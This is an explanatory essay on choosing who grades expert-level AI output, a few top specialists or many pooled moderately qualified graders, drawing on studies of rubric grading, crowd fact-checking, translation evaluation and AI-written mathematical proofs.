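# Few elite experts or many moderately qualified graders: choosing who judges expert-level AI output

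## What a grading panel does and how graders go wrong

Developers and outside evaluators measure an AI system by giving it tasks and judging its answers. A computer can judge answers to multiple-choice questions and programs that have to pass a set of tests, but people have to judge medical advice, legal memos and reviews of physics papers because a computer can't do so reliably. A grader is a person (or, where stated, an AI model) who marks an output right or wrong, scores it or looks for faults in it. A panel is the set of graders who judge the same item, together with the rule that combines their judgments.

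*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) took an AI model's replies to health questions and used a second model to plant a single error in each. An AI judge, which is a language model acting as grader, then scored both versions against a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should or should not contain. In one pair, the altered version gave a dose a hundred times too high, and the two scores were indistinguishable. Clinicians who read a sample of the altered answers agreed unanimously that wrong doses could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Yet wrong doses were among the errors that lowered the rubric scores least, because people writing a rubric can rarely foresee which number will be wrong.

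The evaluator has to decide who reads the answer. One option is a specialist in the exact subject, here perhaps a clinical pharmacologist who works with the drug. Another is a larger number of moderately qualified graders with a general education or some training in the field, such as junior doctors or medical students. Farrow and colleagues used a mixture of five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two of them read each pair of answers, and for 31% of the pairs they disagreed about whether the planted error mattered.

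Evaluators have to choose between a few elite experts and many moderately qualified graders because grading is expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on the everyday work of 44 occupations, professionals compared pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. With nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, testing one model takes about 2,000 hours of professional time.

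### Three jobs for a panel

A panel may have to estimate a quantity, such as a score out of 100 for the medical answer or the chance that a patient who followed it would be harmed. A grader's estimate can be too high or too low by any amount. The panel usually averages the estimates, so one grader's overestimate can offset another's underestimate.

Choosing a verdict is different because the options are few and each vote is either right or wrong. Graders might decide whether an answer is safe, or which of two answers is better. The GDPval graders read a request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Panels that choose verdicts usually go by the majority. Scores often combine many small verdicts, as in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, where a grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion before anyone computes a total.

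Graders have to search for faults without knowing where to look or whether there are any. If one grader spots a wrong dose and can point to the correct one, that is enough to establish the error, however many others missed it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an exercise in which 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted messages to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One draft described a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and one doctor caught all four. A majority vote would have let every faulty draft through, even though at least one doctor had noticed each error. The doctors were clearing a simulated inbox and had not been told to look for errors, so a panel told to search might well do better, but a majority vote would still miss any fault that most of the panel missed.

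### What counts as the right answer

To measure how often a grader is right, an evaluator compares the grader's answers with reference answers, which the evaluator treats as true. Examples of reference answers are a biopsy result for a suspicious scan, the actual outcome for a forecast, and a settled expert verdict for an exam question.

Reference answers can be wrong too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine benchmark questions in their own subfields. They distinguished marks lost to model mistakes, to graders rejecting correct answers, and to defective questions or reference answers. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was (√6/18)P, which is the same quantity. Grading errors and benchmark defects caused most of the lost marks they examined. After correction, the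 score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

Those two percentages cover different sets of questions, because the auditors dropped the flawed ones and kept 116 of 202. On this exam, they examined only questions the model had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed a faulty reference answer that happened to favour the model. Even so, anyone who had scored human graders against the original answers would have counted some of the best graders as wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a separate check and revision of the same exam, leaves some of the exam's questions in dispute.

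In some fields, questions may have no settled answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health AI, three experts rated each item and agreed poorly on every factor. They disagreed because they used different clinical frameworks and held different views on what an AI system should take on at all. A grader can disagree with colleagues on such an item without being wrong, and adding graders will mostly show how opinion is divided.

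### Agreement and accuracy

Reliability is how much graders agree with one another, and accuracy is how closely their judgments match the truth. Evaluators often report reliability because they cannot measure accuracy. As *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) points out, anyone with several judgments of the same item can calculate agreement, even without a true answer, and many teams treat agreement as a substitute for one.

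Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose an AI answer recommends the usual dose of a drug to a patient with failing kidneys, who should get half. Ten general doctors grade the answer. None of them knows about the exception, so all ten wrongly mark the dose as correct. In a second group of ten, seven know the exception and three do not. Only 24 of the 45 possible pairs of graders in that group agree (53%), but the majority verdict is right, so an evaluator who compared the panels by agreement alone would pick the wrong one.

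Qualified people do miss the same thing in practice. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. A gorilla is not a disease, but like an unexpected error in an AI answer, it was something the reviewers had not been asked to look for.

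High agreement can also come from nothing more than a habit of giving the same answer. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged the individual points in human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two scientists judged each of 908 points, and on whether the point was correct they agreed 85.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of reliability, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

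kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was only 0.28. Together with the raw agreement rate, that implies chance agreement of about 80%, roughly what two people would reach if each marked nearly nine points in ten correct without reading them. Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently, is 0.82 on the same judgments. An evaluator could honestly describe these scientists' agreement as "fair" or "almost perfect", and neither label measures how often they were right.

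Different groups of graders can lean in opposite directions. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in chatbots' medical answers, first-pass annotators mostly chose "no error" and agreed with each other on it, while medical experts and fact checkers more often chose "error" and agreed on that. This difference does not show which group was more accurate, because the groups saw different subsets of the material and the experts who settled disputed cases agreed little among themselves. *Beyond Agreement* (2025), a paper on AI in education, recommends that evaluators look for alternatives to agreement as a test of their data.

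### Random error and shared error

Graders' mistakes come in two forms, and a larger panel helps with only one of them.

Random error is a grader's deviation from the truth that is unrelated to the other graders' deviations. Suppose the medical answer deserves 60 points out of 100, and five graders give it 52, 67, 58, 71 and 55. These scores are off by 6.6 points on average, but their mean, 60.6, is off by only 0.6 because the high and low scores largely cancel.

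Shared error occurs when most graders err in the same direction on the same item. Suppose five other graders overlook the wrong dose and give 74, 77, 75, 79 and 72. Their mean is 75.4, more than 15 points too high. Fifty more graders who overlook the dose would bring the mean closer to 75, not to the true score of 60. The second group would also look better to anyone who doesn't know the true score, because its marks span 7 points and the first group's span 19.

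Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare such graders to teams at a shooting range. One team's shots scatter around the target, while another's land close together in the wrong place. They call the scatter "noise" and the shared offset "bias". In an interview in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman said that if 12 underwriters assessed the same risk, averaging their assessments would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. With only 12 assessments, some noise would remain, but he is right that averaging doesn't remove the bias they share.

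Real graders show both forms at once, and records of disagreement capture only part of this. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether an AI answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Consistent differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their marks. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% varied from case to case. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret that remainder as noise, but some of it must reflect real differences between answers, because some answers meet a criterion that others fail and their model had no term for the individual case. The small figure for strictness is the firmer result, and it suggests that an evaluator would gain little by correcting for harsh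 and lenient graders.

This kind of analysis cannot detect errors that all the graders make. If every physician who read a case overlooked the same wrong dose, the case counts as agreement.

### Two senses of "expert"

People call someone an expert because of credentials, such as degrees, years of practice, publications and the regard of colleagues, or because of measured accuracy, meaning that the person's past judgments have been right more often than other people's. The two are easily confused, and evaluators usually recruit on credentials because these are on the résumé. GDPval required its experts to have a record of promotion and recognition and at least four years in their occupation; the average was 14. They also had to pass an interview, a training course and a quiz, which tested their ability to some extent but didn't measure how often they had judged other people's work correctly.

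In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) measured both how experts were regarded and how accurate they were. In six workshops, 123 people working in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions from their own field, then answered the questions. The ratings matched years of experience fairly well but predicted accuracy poorly, and the link with accuracy was not statistically significant in any workshop. The groups had only 13 to 25 people and answered at most ten questions each, so the study could have missed a modest link. In four of the six workshops, the better-regarded people tended to be closer to the truth in their final answers. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them.

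A specialist is someone who knows the subject deeply. That person may still not judge AI answers accurately, and an evaluator can measure their accuracy only with reference answers.

### Three views of who should judge

On the first view, an evaluator should pool many moderately qualified graders. Each makes mistakes fairly often, but they make different ones, so averaging their scores or taking a vote removes much of the error and costs less than hiring a leading specialist.

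People who favor a few specialists reply that only someone who knows the subject can see some faults. If doctors learn the correct dose for a condition by treating patients who have it, ten graders who have never treated such a patient will all approve the wrong dose.

A third group would choose graders by measured accuracy. The evaluator tests candidates on items with known answers, keeps the handful who do best, and averages their judgments. Psychologists call these graders a select crowd. Averaging still cancels some of the individual errors that a large panel would cancel, and weaker graders don't dilute the good judgments. But the method depends on having test items that resemble the real ones.

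Which view is right for a given AI output turns on five questions of fact:

1. Do graders make the same mistakes? The more their errors coincide, the less each additional grader contributes.
2. If only two graders in ten know the right dose, can the evaluator tell that those two are right, or does the majority bury them?
3. Did the others miss the dose because they were hurrying, or because they did not know it? More time might cure the first but not the second.
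4. Can an evaluator identify good judges before the grading starts, and from what evidence?
5. Is the panel voting on a verdict or searching for errors? In a vote two graders against eight lose, while in a search one grader with a demonstrable fault is enough.

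## The case for pooling many moderately qualified graders

The argument for a large panel goes back to the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that voters choose between two answers, one of them right, and that each voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly. It also assumes that they err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under those conditions, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy rises with each larger odd-numbered group, approaching 100%.

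To find the majority's accuracy in a group of n, add up the chances of every result in which more than half the votes are right:

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If nine graders are each right 70% of the time, the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine of them are right are 17.2%, 26.7%, 26.7%, 15.6% and 4.0%, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. With fifteen such graders, that rises to 95%. In principle, then, an evaluator who cannot afford a specialist with 95% accuracy can match that accuracy with a majority vote of fifteen such graders.

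| Accuracy of each grader | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 85% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |

The theorem also implies that when each grader is right less than half the time, adding graders makes the majority verdict less accurate. In the bottom row, where each grader is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right only about 27% of the time. Graders can do worse than chance when an item misleads them, for example when an AI answer gives the usual dose for a patient who needs an unusual one.

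Pooling graders may not improve accuracy, even when their average accuracy is well above 50%. Suppose each grader is right 95% of the time on half the answers and 45% of the time on the other half, which averages 70%. A majority vote of nine graders gets nearly all of the first half right but only 38% of the second, so overall it does no better than one grader.

### Averaging scores

Averaging scores from many graders reduces random error. Suppose each grader's random error has variance σ² (its average squared size) and the errors are independent. The sum of n errors then has variance nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the mean score has an error variance of σ²/n. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving it takes four times as many graders.

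Shared error stays put. If the graders as a group score an item b points too high, then

expected squared error of the mean = b² + σ²/n

Suppose a specialist's scores have a typical random error of 6 points and no shared error, while moderately qualified graders have a typical random error of 12. The average of four such graders is as accurate as the specialist, because 12²/4 = 6². If the graders also share an error of 5 points, which averaging doesn't remove, it takes 14 of them. If they share an error of 6 points, no number of them can match the specialist. The case for pooling therefore depends on the specialist being better mainly because they score more consistently, which an evaluator can match by hiring more graders, rather than because they have knowledge that the other graders all lack.

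### Giving better graders more weight

Condorcet's voters are interchangeable, but real graders differ. An evaluator who knows how accurate each one is can do better than count heads. A vote from a grader who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen answer by p/(1 − p). Multiplying odds amounts to adding their logarithms, so each vote should carry a log-odds weight:

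weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A grader who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses gets zero. The 90% grader outvotes two 70% graders, whose weights add up to 1.69, but loses to three, whose weights add up to 2.54. Someone who is right only 40% of the time gets a negative weight, since the evaluator should lean towards the opposite of that person's choice. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1981 that a suitably weighted vote gives the lowest achievable error rate. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result.

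These weights seem to require reference answers, which an evaluator often lacks. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each grader's error rates without them. It exploits the fact that accurate graders tend to agree with one another, because they are all tracking the same truth, while independent mistakes scatter. For graders who mark AI answers "sound" or "faulty", it works like this:

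1. Give each answer a provisional probability of being faulty, equal to the share of graders who called it faulty.
2. Treating those probabilities as if they were the truth, estimate two rates for each grader: how often the grader marks faulty answers "faulty", and how often the grader marks sound answers "sound". Estimate the overall share of faulty answers as well.
3. Recalculate each answer's probability. Start from the overall share of faulty answers and let each vote shift the odds by as much as that grader's two rates justify. A "faulty" from someone who rarely uses the word counts for a lot, while one from someone who uses it for everything counts for almost nothing.
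4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that, after the first pass, two of five graders match the provisional verdicts 85% of the time and the other three match them 60% of the time. If we simplify by using one accuracy figure per grader, the first two get weights of 1.73 each and the others get 0.41 each. When the two disagree with the three, their combined weight is now about 3.5 against 1.2, so the verdict flips. On the next pass, the flipped verdicts raise the estimated accuracy of the two and lower that of the three.

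The method cannot detect a mistake that most graders share, because it treats their shared answer as correct and marks down anyone who disagrees. It can also fail for other reasons. Purificato and colleagues compared it with a simple majority vote on six real data sets. It raised accuracy from 90.5% to 94.0% on one but did far worse than the majority on the other five. On a task with ten options, it scored 10%, the same as guessing. A score that low suggests that the calculation broke down, not that weighting is a bad idea in general. An evaluator would need at least a few items with known answers to notice such a failure.

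Methods that estimate graders' error patterns without reference answers have little data to work with when the panel is small. *BayesJudge* (2026) used such a method to compare experts with crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). With one expert and one crowd worker, the two groups' error patterns were barely distinguishable. The difference became clear only with two experts and four crowd workers. The experts disagreed in varied ways, while the crowd workers defaulted to calling a tie.

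### When a plain majority is enough

Evaluators often don't need to weight graders' votes. Purificato and colleagues worked out when a simple majority is as accurate as the best possible rule. In the simplest case, graders choose between two options and all have the same error rate, below one half, on both. A majority is then optimal as long as each option is correct more often than a single grader is wrong. If graders checking answers for faults err 30% of the time, a majority is optimal as long as between 30% and 70% of the answers are faulty.

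To see why, consider a panel that splits five to four. Eight of the votes cancel, which leaves the evidence of a single grader. If only 10% of the AI's answers are faulty, one 70% grader's word is too weak to overturn that starting expectation, and an answer that five of nine graders call faulty is still sound about 79% of the time. To make the fewest mistakes overall, the evaluator should require six votes out of nine. (If missing a fault does more harm than raising a false alarm, a lower bar may be better.)

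In one data set of 500 evenly balanced two-option items, each with 20 votes, individual graders were right about 64% of the time, while a plain majority vote was right 94.2% of the time. The best rule constructed from the graders' estimated error rates gave exactly the same verdicts as the majority.

### Non-experts and experts on language tasks

In AI research, replacing experts with pooled non-experts owes much to Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), who tested the practice in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label material that experts had already labelled. They collected ten answers for each item, for a total of 21,690 labels at a cost of $25.82.

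In five tasks, workers rated the emotions in news headlines, rated how similar two words were, judged whether one sentence followed from another, put events in order, and decided which sense of "president" a text was using. On word similarity, their averaged ratings correlated 0.952 with the reference scores, against 0.958 for an earlier group of ten people. On whether one sentence followed from another, the majority vote matched the reference answer 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of items. On the order of events, the majority vote matched the reference 94% of the time. Snow and colleagues also used a small number of expert labels to estimate each worker's error rates, then weighted the votes by those estimates. This added about 4 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the ordering task.

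The headlines gave the most direct comparison, because six experts had rated each one. Snow and colleagues measured how well one expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other five, then counted how many non-experts had to be averaged to do as well. Across the six emotions and an overall positive-or-negative rating, it took about four. It took two for anger, disgust and sadness, seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, ten were not enough. Their average correlated 0.689 with the experts, compared with 0.711 for a single expert. The experts also agreed with each other most on fear, so individual experts made less random error, which left the crowd less to gain from averaging.

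Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural and learnable. Anyone who reads English can tell which of two events came first, and learning what "president" means doesn't take years of training. Their results show that pooling can remove carelessness and personal quirks from judgments that ordinary people can make, but they don't show that ten ordinary readers could check a proof.

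### What it means to match an expert

The average of several non-experts' ratings can follow the expert consensus more closely than one expert's ratings do, even if every non-expert knows less. A single expert's ratings contain random error too, and the average may contain less of it. This is an advantage if the evaluator would otherwise use one expert. But averaging also reduces the error in experts' ratings, so a panel that agrees with experts as well as one expert does may still be less accurate than a panel of three experts.

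Correlation also ignores constant differences in scoring. If non-experts scored every answer 20 points too high, their scores could still correlate perfectly with the experts' scores. This wouldn't affect the ranking of AI systems, but it would matter when deciding whether an answer is good enough to use.

If experts share an error, a panel scored against their answers gets credit for repeating it and loses credit for avoiding it. Snow and colleagues found such a case. On 177 uses of "president", the crowd's verdict differed from the reference answer once, by nine votes to one. The sentence was about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, and the reference answer had marked him as the head of a company. Experts can also reasonably disagree. The three who rated conversations for *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) sometimes did, so the researchers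 advised against treating expert ratings as the truth.

### Lay crowds and fact-checkers

Judging whether news is accurate is harder than naming an emotion, and some people do it professionally. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. Separately, 1,128 Americans rated articles from the headline and opening sentence alone, taking about 36 seconds per article. The researchers averaged ratings from equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

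The fact-checkers' ratings correlated 0.62 with each other on average. When laypeople could see who had published the article, the average rating from eight of them correlated 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, a difference too small to rule out chance. With 22 laypeople the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the correlation among fact-checkers. Ten laypeople's ratings cost about 90 cents per article.

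Allen and colleagues also tested whether the weaker raters made the crowd's judgments worse. People with more political knowledge agreed better with the fact-checkers, but a crowd of 26 drawn only from the more knowledgeable half did not do significantly better than a mixed crowd of 26. Once the panel is large enough, the weaker raters' random errors largely cancel out. Selecting more knowledgeable raters still saved money, because it roughly halved the number of people needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement.

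Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, got a result less favorable to crowds. They collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular news stories from laypeople and fact-checkers, all within 72 hours of publication. Their article *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) gives the main figures. One fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Crowds of randomly chosen laypeople matched it less than 63% of the time, and crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. Machine-learning methods for combining the answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles.

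The two teams set different tests. Godel and colleagues used only stories from low-quality sources, showed people the full article, and asked for a verdict before others had much time to check the story. Many of Allen's articles were months or years old.

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, found further reasons for the gap. Allen's main comparison scored the crowd against the average of three fact-checkers, but scored each fact-checker against only one other, which is a noisier target. When both were scored against a single fact-checker, the crowd did slightly worse. Godel's sample was small enough that the difference between 62% and 69% could have arisen by chance.

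Resnick and colleagues then ran a larger study, with funding from Facebook, on 368 articles from both collections. Four journalists and three separate groups of 54 lay raters judged each article. One lay group only read the article, another also had to search for evidence, and the third reviewed links that the searchers had found. The study scored every panel, lay or professional, by how well its average rating predicted the rating of a journalist outside the panel.

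| What lay raters did | To match 1 journalist | To match 2 | To match 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 7.7 raters | more than 54 | more than 54 |
| Searched for evidence themselves | 3.4 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Reviewed links from other raters | 3.8 | 13.6 | more than 54 |

At a dollar per rating, four people who searched could replace one journalist for $4. Searching may not fully explain this result, because more people failed or abandoned the qualifying test for the search group, and those who remained may have been more diligent. The comparison between searching and reviewing links also supports the theory. Reviewing links gave slightly better individual ratings, but panels of five or more did better when each member had searched separately, probably because people who read the same links made some of the same mistakes.

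The figures also fit the variance formula. Ratings from two laypeople who had searched correlated at only 0.47, compared with 0.65 for two journalists, so lay ratings contained much more random error. The average ratings of two separate groups of 18 laypeople correlated at 0.94, almost exactly as the formula predicts. For panels of unlimited size, the formula predicts a correlation with an outside journalist of about 0.76 for laypeople and 0.81 for journalists. On these articles, then, laypeople shared few errors that journalists did not also make, and most of the journalists' advantage came from having less random error in their individual ratings.

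On Godel's low-quality sources, 19 or more lay raters still outperformed three journalists, so the choice of articles does not seem to explain the earlier failure, but timing might. Resnick's raters worked weeks or months after publication, when a search could turn up someone else's correction. People who grade an AI system's new proof or unusual treatment plan are closer to the position of Godel's raters, because nobody has published a correction yet.

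### Texts that divide experts too

Evaluators usually turn to specialists for the hardest items, assuming that specialists will agree where others are confused. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested a version of this assumption with political texts. Five political scientists with doctorates, working on topics they specialized in, used written rules to decide whether passages were about climate security or fiscal policy. The three researchers, doctoral students in political science who don't specialize in those topics, labelled the same passages.

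On passages where 13 AI models had mostly agreed, the specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time. Where the models were most divided, the specialists' agreement fell to 60%, and agreement among the doctoral students fell by a similar amount. An evaluator who hires one specialist to judge passages like these will get a verdict that depends heavily on which specialist they hire. The comparison is small, with 20 passages on each topic, and it measures only agreement, so it can't show whether the specialists were right more often.

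Clearer instructions seemed to help more than expertise did. On another task, rewriting the rules to define the categories better raised the doctoral students' agreement from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Crowd workers were less reliable than the students and agreed poorly even on the easy passages. Nakamura and colleagues' results therefore support using attentive people with some training in the field more than they support using whoever is available online.

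*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) found something similar on its hardest items. In the study, 420 crowd workers compared answers to search queries, some written by people and some by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Five workers judged each of 1,352 pairs on seven qualities, including coverage and how easy the answer was to follow. Their agreement averaged only 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha. Dropping the quarter of workers rated least competent by a relative of the Dawid-Skene method raised agreement to 0.41. Some of that rise is automatic, because the method rates workers partly by how well they agree with everyone else.

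Three of the researchers served as experts on 30 pairs that had split the crowd, and they reached almost no agreement either. They chose the neutral option more often than the crowd workers, who tended to avoid it, whereas *BayesJudge* found the opposite pattern. A split crowd may therefore have meant that the two answers were about equally good. But Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness because checking it would have meant comparing each answer closely with its sources. Their study supports using crowds to judge which answer is fuller or clearer, but a factual error such as a wrong dose could have gone unnoticed.

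Graders with some training can still disagree when the categories are subtle. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) describes a semester spent teaching 24 linguistics students to label how speakers in TED talks express feelings and judgments, after which the students still did not agree well. However, only two students labelled each talk, and none of the 24 was a native English speaker. The study shows how unreliable individual labels can be on such a task, but it did not test whether a larger pool of graders would have produced more reliable ones.

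### Can a diverse group beat the ablest?

The argument so far is that pooling helps weaker graders catch up with stronger ones. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page went further, arguing that a diverse group can do better than a group of the strongest individuals. In their simulation, problem solvers look for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each follows a short routine, such as checking the points three, seven and eleven steps ahead and moving whenever one of them is higher. When one gets stuck, the next takes over from the same point. Randomly chosen teams found higher values on average than teams of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers had similar routines and got stuck in the same places.

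Hong and Page also offered a theorem that a randomly drawn team will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the best individuals, if both the pool and the team are large enough. It assumes that no solver always finds the highest point, and that whenever the search gets stuck below that point, someone in the pool can find an improvement.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once repaired. In a large enough pool, the "best" team consists of copies of the single best solver, so its members all get stuck in the same places. The random team is assumed to be large enough to include someone who can move on from any of those places, so the assumptions already contain the conclusion. Thompson attributed the simulation's result to randomness, which often helps search algorithms, and not to diversity.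 The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019, but his defense covers only the model and does not establish that real teams meet the theorem's conditions.

In the model, members take turns improving one solution, and everyone can see when a change improves it. Graders who vote on whether a treatment plan is safe have no comparable way to see which answer is better. The result could therefore apply at most to graders who search for faults they can demonstrate to one another.

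Some earlier research found that groups mixing intuitive and analytical thinkers did better than groups of analytical thinkers alone. Allen and colleagues' data allow a modest test of whether such mixing helps a panel that pools its ratings. On the 207 news articles, the mixed groups did no better and, if anything, slightly worse.

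## The case for relying on a few top specialists

Pooling works when most graders have a fair chance of seeing what is wrong with an answer, so the case for specialists starts with answers whose faults most graders can't see. Suppose an AI system's proof contains a false step. A specialist in that branch of mathematics has an 80% chance of noticing it, while mathematicians from other fields have a 10% chance each. Alone, the specialist would reject 800 of 1,000 such proofs. If eight of the others join the panel and the majority decides, the panel rejects about four, because the others outvote the specialist almost every time, even if they are able and careful.

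An evaluator could give the specialist's vote more weight, but would first have to identify the specialist, and neither reputation nor agreement with the other graders is a reliable way to do that. Letting graders abstain helps if they know their limits. *RMA* (2026), a test of AI agents on research mathematics, allowed experts to decline any problem outside their expertise. Extra effort doesn't always make up for missing knowledge. Even with web access, skilled non-experts got most of the graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark wrong.

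People who favor specialists make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that specialists find errors that other graders miss. If a specialist calls a step in a proof false and everyone else accepts it, a counterexample can settle who is mistaken, and the evaluator wants the more accurate verdict. The second is that specialists judge a different quality. A therapist may object to a chatbot's reply that its reader found comforting, and both may be right, because the therapist is judging whether the reply will do good and the reader is describing how it felt. In that case, the evaluator has to decide which quality to measure before choosing graders.

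### Professional translators and crowd workers

In machine translation, the choice of graders began to matter once the systems became good. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues reported that bilingual crowd workers saw no significant difference between a professional's translations of Chinese news and those of the team's system. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) objected that the studies supporting crowdsourced ratings had used older, weaker systems. Most bilingual people can tell a garbled sentence from a fluent one, but it takes more skill to choose between two fluent sentences that differ slightly in meaning.

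In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues examined leading systems from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. The texts were news translated from English into German and from Chinese into English. For each segment, which is roughly a sentence, three professional translators each marked up to five errors, without knowing which of the ten translations came from people. The penalty was usually 5 points for a major error, 1 point for a minor one, and 25 points for a hopelessly garbled segment.

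The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The competition's official scores had ranked the only human translation they covered from Chinese last of nine. Among the translations from English, the lowest official score had gone to a human version that linguists had reworded to be less literal. The professionals ranked that version third of ten, ahead of all seven mach translations. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate.

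The official scores are a poor test of crowd workers, though, because researchers and translators produced the German scores, and the crowd workers who rated translations from Chinese compared them with a reference translation instead of the original. Freitag and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rated the same segments from 0 to 6. For German, the crowd's ranking reversed only 4 of the 45 pairs of systems relative to the professionals' error marking. For Chinese, it reversed 18, close to the 22 or 23 expected from a random order. The professionals who used the 0-to-6 scale ranked the systems almost exactly as the error markers had, so the difference came mainly from who was rating, not from the marking scheme.

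The crowd workers also barely separated good translations from bad ones. Their average scores for the German translations spanned 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. Each average covered more than a thousand segments, so most of the crowd's random error should have canceled out. The remaining error was probably a bias the workers shared, although the Chinese systems' scores were so close that chance could explain some of the reversals.

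### Proofs that looked right

A mathematician who objects to a proof can often show that the objection is correct. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own unpublished research and kept their solutions encrypted for about a week while AI companies and members of the public tried to answer them. Scientific American reported that almost as soon as the answers came out, experts were questioning solutions that had initially appeared credible.

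OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues thought six of the company's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days after posting the proofs, the company named only five in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It had first believed its proof for question 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Two of the remaining five were in fields that many of the team knew well, according to one of its researchers.

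The organizers had tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini, and each question's author explained what went wrong. Question 2 asks whether a single function works for every member of an infinite family. Some AI attempts constructed a different function for each member, a much easier problem with a well-known solution. In the best attempt, the AI chose a suitable function but relied on a supposedly standard result, part of which is never true. Paul Nelson, who wrote the question, knew the strategy could not succeed, so he found the false statement by looking for the first claim in the proof that is not true in general.

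Mohammed Abouzaid did much the same with question 8, which is about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. The AI smoothed the surface near each corner and along each edge, then joined the pieces. Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap before he found it, because the proof never explained how the separate choices fitted together. A careful reading of one version turned up the assumption that the edges and corners have neighborhoods that don't overlap. They must overlap, since every edge ends at a corner. Once someone points to that line, a non-specialist can follow the objection, but it took a specialist to know that the proof needed another look. (Abouzaid thought the proof could be repaired with a lot of extra calculation.)

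For question 7, Shmuel Weinberger refuted a key lemma with a very simple counterexample, a shift of the number line. He also used an earlier paper to show that no proof relying only on the properties the AI had used could succeed. A grader who knows such a result can reject a whole family of proofs without finding the faulty line in each. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), one of the proofs that Google DeepMind's system Aletheia produced for the same question was valid, and another contained a "highly concealed, fatal error".

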